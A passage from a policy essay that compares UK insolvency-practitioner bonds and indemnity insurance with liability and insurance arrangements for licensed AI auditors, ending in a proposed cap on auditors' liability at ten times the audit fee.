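| Professional indemnity insurance | Claims for professional mistakes, such as negligence | The IPA requires "an appropriate level" |

If the furniture maker has £60,000 of assets and the liquidator steals them all, the case-specific bond should repay the money. If the liquidator honestly but carelessly sells £60,000 of machinery for £20,000, the bonds pay nothing. Someone would have to claim against the liquidator, whose indemnity insurance might pay.

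In December 2024 the government raised the general bond from £250,000, where it had stood since 1986. The new rules also require bonds to cover the reasonable costs of the practitioner who takes over, and to stay open to claims for at least two years after the original practitioner leaves the case. The rules became compulsory for all new bonds in January 2026. R3's *Small IP firms to be hit hardest by enabling bond changes* reports a forecast that the extra cost would fall most heavily on small firms. It also reports that some practitioners worried about the effect on creditors' returns.

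These sums are tiny beside the damage that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent. The FRONTIER Act's threshold for catastrophic property damage is $1 billion. At about $1.30 to the pound, the general bond is worth just under $1 million, about a thousandth of that threshold. If 50 AI auditors pooled bonds of this size, they would have £37.5 million, only about 5% of the threshold.

Fraud bonds also fit AI auditing poorly. An auditor doesn't control other people's money as a liquidator does, so can't steal it. An auditor could still take a bribe for a favourable report or steal a copy of the model. Model theft is a serious danger at the higher assurance levels, but a model may be worth billions of dollars, and no small audit firm could buy a bond based on its value. Security checks and restricted access would protect the developer better.

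Careless auditing is the more likely problem, so indemnity insurance is the more useful part of the insolvency model. A policy of a few million pounds could compensate a developer whose auditor leaked a confidential document or failed to carry out tests the developer had paid for, but it could not compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

### Whether insurers would cover AI auditors

An insurer could probably price ordinary claims against an AI auditor from similar claims against security firms and accountants. Catastrophic claims are harder to price. Suppose an auditor charges $500,000 for an audit and could be liable for $1 billion. If the chance of having to pay is one in 10,000, the expected loss is $100,000, a fifth of the fee. If the chance is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $1 million, twice the fee. An insurer without loss data can't tell which figure is closer, so it would probably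 exclude catastrophic claims or set a low limit.

Who bears the loss depends largely on whether victims could sue the auditor. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to investors who relied on the accounts when buying its shares. A business that lost money in an AI-assisted cyberattack and had never read the audit report would probably have an even weaker claim. But in *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal allowed an injured passenger to pursue an inspector who had certified a light aircraft as fit to fly. Someone injured by a model that an auditor had approved might rely on that case. Parliament could specify when auditors are liable in the law that created the licence, which would also help insurers price their cover.

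#### Whether liability would drive good auditors away

In its 2021 insolvency consultation, the UK government asked whether practitioners should have to compensate people harmed by poor service. Creditor organisations and practitioners raised a similar worry, warning that this could make practitioners too cautious and put them off large or contentious cases, leaving more of those cases to the Official Receivers. The government still thought compensation was needed and promised detailed proposals.

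In insolvency, Official Receivers take the cases nobody else wants, but no public body has a duty to audit a frontier developer that can't find an auditor. The most careful auditors might also be the first to leave, because they understand the risk best and have other work. Those who remained could include firms with no assets, which have little to lose from a lawsuit.

The FRONTIER Act, at the other extreme, gives licensed IVOs almost complete immunity. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. Brundage and colleagues prefer targeted protection, designed to avoid a gap in liability, for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice.

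A cap on auditors' liability would be a better compromise than immunity. British insolvency law already limits what a practitioner must pay under a direct sanctions order to what they earned from the case. For AI auditors, Parliament could set the limit at ten times the audit fee and require insurance up to that amount. An auditor who charged $500,000 would risk $5 million for carelessness, which is large enough to deter it but small enough to insure. Dishonest auditors would get no cap. The developer, which built the model and earns most of the money from it, would remain liable for the rest of the loss.
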